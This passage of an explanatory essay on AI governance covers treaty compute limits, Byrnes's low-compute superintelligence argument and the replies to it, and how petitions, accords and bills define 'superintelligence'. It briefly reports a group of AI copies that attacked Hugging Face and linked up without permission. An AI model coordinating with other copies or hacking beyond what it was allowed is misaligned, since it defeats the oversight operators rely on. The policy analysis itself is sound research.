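| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 12 weeks | Less than 1 chip |

Within three years, a government would have to monitor individual H100s to get the protection that a limit of 16 gives now. Scher and colleagues expect the trend to eventually make ordinary home computers dangerous, which they don't want anyone to monitor. The EU threshold would weaken in the same way. After four years, a developer could use about 10^23 FLOP to match a model that now needs 10^25.

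A single idea can also bring several years' progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. The treaty would therefore also ban research aimed at superintelligence. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only approved methods, so if inspectors found an unfamiliar one, it would suggest that someone had broken the ban. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to cover.

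The limits on training might slow algorithmic progress even without a research ban, since researchers often need large experiments to learn whether an idea works. The threefold rate comes from years when computing power for experiments was growing fast, so the last row of the table may be pessimistic. Even so, a limit that nobody updates will get weaker as algorithms improve.

### Byrnes's objection: superintelligence on very little hardware

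Everything so far assumes that a much better AI will need a lot of compute, at least the first time someone trains it. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might behave, disputes this in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects a small group to build superintelligence with a new kind of AI that needs "frighteningly little" compute.

He believes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models lack and make up for with enormous amounts of compute and engineering. His evidence is the human brain. Its outer layer, the cortex, consists of roughly 100 million similar units, and the plan for the whole brain fits in a small genome. With that one design, humans invented farming, science and computers, none of which evolution prepared them for. He concludes that a far more efficient way of learning exists and that researchers may discover it at some point.

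Byrnes guesses that about one gaming graphics card could run an AI with human-level ability and speed, and that a single card could even train it. He expects training to take 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-4 took and 1/500 of the EU threshold. MIRI's treaty would require approval for a run of that size because it is twice the monitoring limit. But Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, and nobody inspects a cluster that small. At a third of their theoretical speed, ten H100s would finish the run in about ten weeks.

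He also thinks that getting from the first impressive system of this kind to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of work, compared with millions in *AI 2027*. The transition would take at most two years, and perhaps only weeks. Tens of thousands of groups could then train a superintelligence, so knowing the location of every giant data centre would help only slightly. He expects all this to happen in 5 to 25 years.

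If he is right, quality would have the smallest computing footprint of the three forms, whereas with today's methods it has one of the largest. An advantage in numbers would follow, because if each chip could run one or more human-level minds, the world's chips could run hundreds of millions of minds.

### Replies to Byrnes

The most detailed reply, in a comment under the post, is that people usually build an inefficient version of a technology before an efficient one. The commenter expects early versions of a new kind of AI to need perhaps 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning, and to work alongside language models for a while. Somebody with a much bigger cluster would have a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Using Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10^22 FLOP for the efficient version,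 an early version would need 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is twice the EU threshold and 20 times MIRI's limit. Regulators would have some warning, though perhaps not much more than a year.

The same commenter disputes that going beyond human level takes little extra effort. Go programs needed roughly 30 to 300 times as much compute to get from skilled human level to far above the best players. Multiplying Byrnes's figure by the same factor gives 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take ten H100s about 6 to 60 years. A small group might therefore build a human-level mind unnoticed but still need a large cluster to build a superhuman one.

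Byrnes says that anyone who predicts slow progress has to name the bottleneck that would hold back an already impressive system, and he cannot think of one. He adds that once researchers understand the brain in outline, about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers would help them with the details. A commenter replies that a 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, yet making them good took years of work.

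Whether these rules could detect a training run depends largely on how much computation the brain does. At 10^15 FLOP per second, a common estimate, 30 years of learning comes to about 10^24 FLOP. That is also MIRI's limit for banned training, and it would take ten H100s at least nine years. Byrnes's figure implies that the brain does about a fiftieth of that, or that an AI could learn with much less computation than a person. Nobody knows which estimate is closer, but at the lower one the run would take a few weeks in a basement, while at the higher one it would need a cluster large enough to detect.

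The same commenter gives about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100-equivalents would take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent within two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. This estimate covers only the most sudden version of Byrnes's scenario, and slower versions could still escape limits on compute.

Events since 2025 count against one part of his forecast, that language models would remain research tools comparable to software editors and search engines. By August 2026, Anthropic rated Claude as leading about a quarter of its AI research. This doesn't make compute limits safer, because if language models can do research on their own, they might find the efficient method sooner than people would.

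Scher and colleagues largely accept Byrnes's point about the weakness. They write that the agreement they propose "would not be robust" if a low-compute approach succeeded, which is another reason for the research ban. Byrnes thinks governments have almost no chance of stopping people from experimenting with small models and publishing the results. He recalls that the US once put export controls on an algorithm, but it spread anyway and the courts found the controls unconstitutional.

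Limits on large training runs may even push researchers in the direction Byrnes fears, because scientists who can't get approval for a big run have more reason to look for methods that don't need one. Byrnes says researchers seeking a replacement for language models already present their work as safer, and he expects regulators to believe them. Scher and colleagues chose a broad definition of AI partly because a ban on machine learning alone could encourage people to invent something the ban doesn't cover.

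## The word "superintelligence" in statements and agreements since 2025

A ban on superintelligence has to define the word so that developers know what they may not build, unlike a limit on computing power, which inspectors can check by counting operations and chips. Since 2025 the word has appeared in a mass petition, a White House accord, the American name for talks with China and a bill in Congress. Two test cases help show what each text covers: a million copies of a human-level AI working together, and a single human-level mind that thinks a hundred times faster than a person.

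### The Statement on Superintelligence

The earliest of these texts is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 petition from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The petition has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a copy run by the campaign group Ekō.

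The call itself does not define superintelligence. The only description is in the context paragraph above it, which refers to a superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's general definition and, like it, does not specify how the system outperforms humans.

"All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone together. A million human-level copies would beat any individual at a large project, such as checking every line of a bank's software. But they might not beat the best mathematician to a proof that depends on one hard insight, so they would probably not win at "essentially all" tasks. They would clearly fall short of everyone together, because a million is 0.02% of the world's five billion working-age people.

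The fast mind would beat people at almost any task with a deadline. Without a deadline, an equally able person would reach the same answer later, so the fast mind qualifies only if finishing sooner counts as outperforming. It would also have to match the best specialist in every field, though it could fit a year of study into less than four days. A far better mind would meet the description much more easily, so the statement fits the quality form best.

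### One word for all AI

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a supervising committee of the board. Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* reports that the term "super intelligence" appears only in the accord's title. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that the promises apply to companies that train and deploy "frontier models", meaning the most advanced ones.

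The accord would therefore cover a frontier model whether one copy or a million were running, but it might not cover a million copies of an older model. The companies did promise to monitor models after release and to stop them hacking "in unintended ways", which could apply to a group like the one that attacked Hugging Face. None of the four promises becomes stricter as the number of copies or their speed rises.

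Trump also signed an executive order that day telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, which prints the order in full, describes the change as an attempt to improve the technology's public image. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, calls it rebranding AI with "an existing term of art".

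For now, the order uses the existing federal definition of artificial intelligence. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401* gives that definition, which covers machine-based systems that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that humans define. It includes both test cases, but also spam filters. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* concludes that the order changes the government's vocabulary without changing which technologies federal law covers. It adds that federal terms may diverge from those in state laws and international standards.

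Trump gave his science adviser until 28 November to propose a new legal definition that reflects the abilities described at the start of the order. That passage gives little basis for a definition. It praises systems that "increasingly amplify human ingenuity" and exceed what scientists imagined when they coined the term "artificial intelligence" 70 years ago, but neither description compares AI with people.

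Partners of the United States have begun to use the new word too. On 15 November the United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which concerns the protection of technology supply chains. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text. The declaration plans a working group on "SI adoption in key sectors". That phrase makes sense only if "SI" includes present-day AI, since nobody can adopt a system that doesn't exist yet.

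Singapore signed this declaration, but in September it had joined the European Union and 19 other countries in a statement about "frontier AI". The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that these governments want an international body to convene countries when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The "Paris call" of November, which six governments and ten AI companies have signed, is about "frontier models", according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

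China and the United States use different names for their AI talks. On 20 September, senior officials pledged further discussions on AI safety, The Straits Times reports. After Trump met Xi Jinping, Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Under the definition Trump signed a few days later, the two names mean the same thing. Neither name makes clear whether the two sides intend to discuss current hacking incidents, future AI that surpasses human intelligence, or both.

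Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported in September that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, distinguishes this permanent ban from a temporary pause on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, which would last until a federal review process is running. Only the ban needs a definition of superintelligence, because the pause is based on the amount of computation used in training.

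| Text | What brings a system under it | A million human-level copies | One human-level mind at 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Outperforming all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Doubtful | Only if finishing sooner counts |
| White House Accord | Being a frontier model | If the model is one | If the model is one |
| US executive order | Being AI of any kind | Yes | Yes |
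| Sanders–Casar pause | More than 10^25 operations in training | If training passed that figure | If training passed that figure |

Only under the Statement on Superintelligence could running more copies, or running one faster, change the answer.

### The case for one word

Software is easy to copy, so anyone who builds a better mind can soon have many copies of it. Rendall and colleagues write that AIs able to copy themselves could become "not only more powerful than human beings but also far more numerous". Whichever form of superintelligence comes first could also do the research that leads to the others, so someone who worried about only one form might relax too early.

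A broad word also leaves fewer loopholes. If a pledge covered only better minds, a developer could sometimes get a similar result by letting an existing model think for longer or running more copies of it. A petition also has to be short, and people can reasonably oppose building something that would surpass them at everything without first deciding how fast it should be.

The single word "superintelligence" would also be more accurate if a few abilities accounted for most of human reasoning. A reader of *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* suggests that they may, citing Tim Ferriss, a writer and investor who succeeded in several unrelated fields by using a few general rules about learning. The example is weak evidence because, as another reader replies, successful people often misremember why they succeeded, and we hear much less from people who followed the same rules and failed.

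### Is intelligence a single scale?

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel criticise the common picture of AI climbing a ladder from narrow AI to human-level AI to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. There are many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to decide how much each one counts.

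Suppose an AI scores 10 at programming and 2 at interpreting photographs, while a person scores 5 at both. If the two skills count equally, the AI leads by 6 to 5 on average. If interpreting photographs counts three times as much as programming, the person leads by 5 to 4, even though neither one's scores have changed.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to "human-level" as a standard. It shifts over time. For example, people regarded chess as a peak of human intellect until machines mastered it. It also favours things our species is good at, such as language, over things we do badly, such as holding many items in memory. They propose that we stop ranking intelligence by levels altogether. They expect AI to be far better than us at some tasks and worse at others, a pattern that the philosopher Susan Schneider includes in what she calls "hyperintelligence". Schneider warns that people who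 expect AI to become like us before it surpasses us may be caught off guard.

The lack of a single scale of intelligence is a serious problem for the Statement on Superintelligence. An AI that planned wars better than any general but kept miscounting the objects in a photograph might never outperform people at "essentially all" tasks, in which case the prohibition would never apply to it. Some comparisons are still possible without a single scale, because a system that beats another at every task is ahead however much each task counts. The statement avoids the weighting problem by requiring superiority at essentially all tasks, but this sets a very high bar.

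The objection is also much stronger against quality than against speed or number. Anyone with access to the machines can count copies or measure tokens per second, but there is no comparable unit for better thinking. Splitting superintelligence into three forms would make speed and number easier to define but leave quality as vague as before.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* divides the word differently, according to the three senses in which Bostrom uses "intelligence". It argues that an AI with absurd goals, such as filling the universe with paperclips, is likely if intelligence is only skill at planning, but highly unlikely if intelligence is the full range of human mental abilities. An AI with all those abilities could also reflect on whether its goals were worth having.

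The Statement on Superintelligence describes the whole bundle, so by this reasoning its signatories have less to fear than they think. That seems wrong, because an AI could be excellent at examining its goals and still keep them. As one reader points out, people with great learning and skill at moral argument have held terrible moral views. The essay is more convincing on the narrower point that two people can agree superintelligence is dangerous while picturing quite different machines.

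### The case for separate words

The three forms of superintelligence don't have to arrive together. Copying an AI is easy, but a large population of AIs can exist for years before a much better or much faster one does. By 2025 OpenAI had enough chips to do the work of millions of people on tasks that AI can do, although no AI surpassed people at nearly everything. Extra speed was still expensive in early 2026.

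Separate words for faster, more numerous and better AI would also make it easier to match safeguards to dangers. Officials worried about AI replacing soldiers and clerks need to know how many copies are running. Security teams facing a fast attacker need advance permission to respond. Neither measure would stop a developer from training a much better mind.

Using one word for different forms of superintelligence also makes claims about an international race unclear. Rendall and colleagues write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". That could be true even if China were racing to build enormous numbers of ordinary AI workers rather than minds far better than ours. They also quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, he changed this at the signing to "Whoever wins super intelligence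 wins". A country that believes it has to win needs to know whether winning means having the best AI or the most AI.

### One pledge, written three ways

The Statement on Superintelligence can be rewritten for each form while keeping its two conditions for lifting the ban. The numerical limits here are only examples.

| Form | Nobody should, until the conditions are met... | Still allowed |
|---|---|---|
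| Numbers | run more than 100,000 copies of a human-level AI as a coordinated group | One much better or much faster mind |
| Speed | run a human-level AI at more than ten times human speed | A billion copies at ordinary speed |
| Quality | train an AI that can do vital intellectual work no human team could do in practice | Any number of human-level copies, at any speed |

The first version would restrict how people use AI but not how they develop it. A company could train a human-level model and sell millions of copies to separate customers, as long as the copies didn't work together. Most disputes would therefore be about what counts as "coordinated", such as whether ten firms are coordinating if each runs 90,000 copies and the copies trade with one another all day. Operators would also have to prevent copies from forming groups on their own, since the members of the Hugging Face group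 linked up without permission, though that group was far below the limit.

The speed version would make the same model legal on one setting and illegal on another. Ten times human speed is about 84 tokens per second by Epoch's conversion. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark already writes more than ten times faster than that, so it would be legal only if it did not count as "human-level". Most businesses would lose little because they could run more copies instead, but security teams would lose more because attackers who ignored the pledge could still operate at full speed.

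In the quality version, the original word "development" fits well, because a better mind comes mainly from training, but it is hard to decide which work counts. If superhuman ability in one field is enough, AlphaFold, which only predicts protein shapes, might already break the pledge. If the AI must surpass people in every field, the lopsided AI that Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect would never break it. The drafters would have to name the fields where they feared superhuman ability, such as weapons design, hacking, persuasion and AI research, and find a way to predict what a model could do before anyone trained it.

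The condition that superintelligence be "safe and controllable" would require different evidence for each form. Tests on one copy show little about how 100,000 would behave together. The developer of a faster mind would have to show that people could stop it in time, and the developer of a better one would have to show that its overseers could tell when its explanations were false.

Public support is just as hard to judge. Landes reports that about 33 local measures restricting data centres passed in November's elections, but voters were mostly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. The measures may limit how many AIs companies can run, but they don't necessarily show what voters think of superintelligence.

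Rewriting the pledge also weakens one argument for using the single word "superintelligence". A ban on training better minds still applies if a million AI researchers do the training, although inspectors would have less time to notice a violation. A pledge could therefore keep one word and define it with three clauses joined by "or". The drawback would be political, because many people who oppose building a mind far beyond ours may not want to limit the number of AI clerks.

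A petition can leave that disagreement unsettled, but a law such as Sanders and Casar's, with penalties that Landes puts at up to 20 years in prison, has to specify in advance whether a million copies of an ordinary AI count as a superintelligence.
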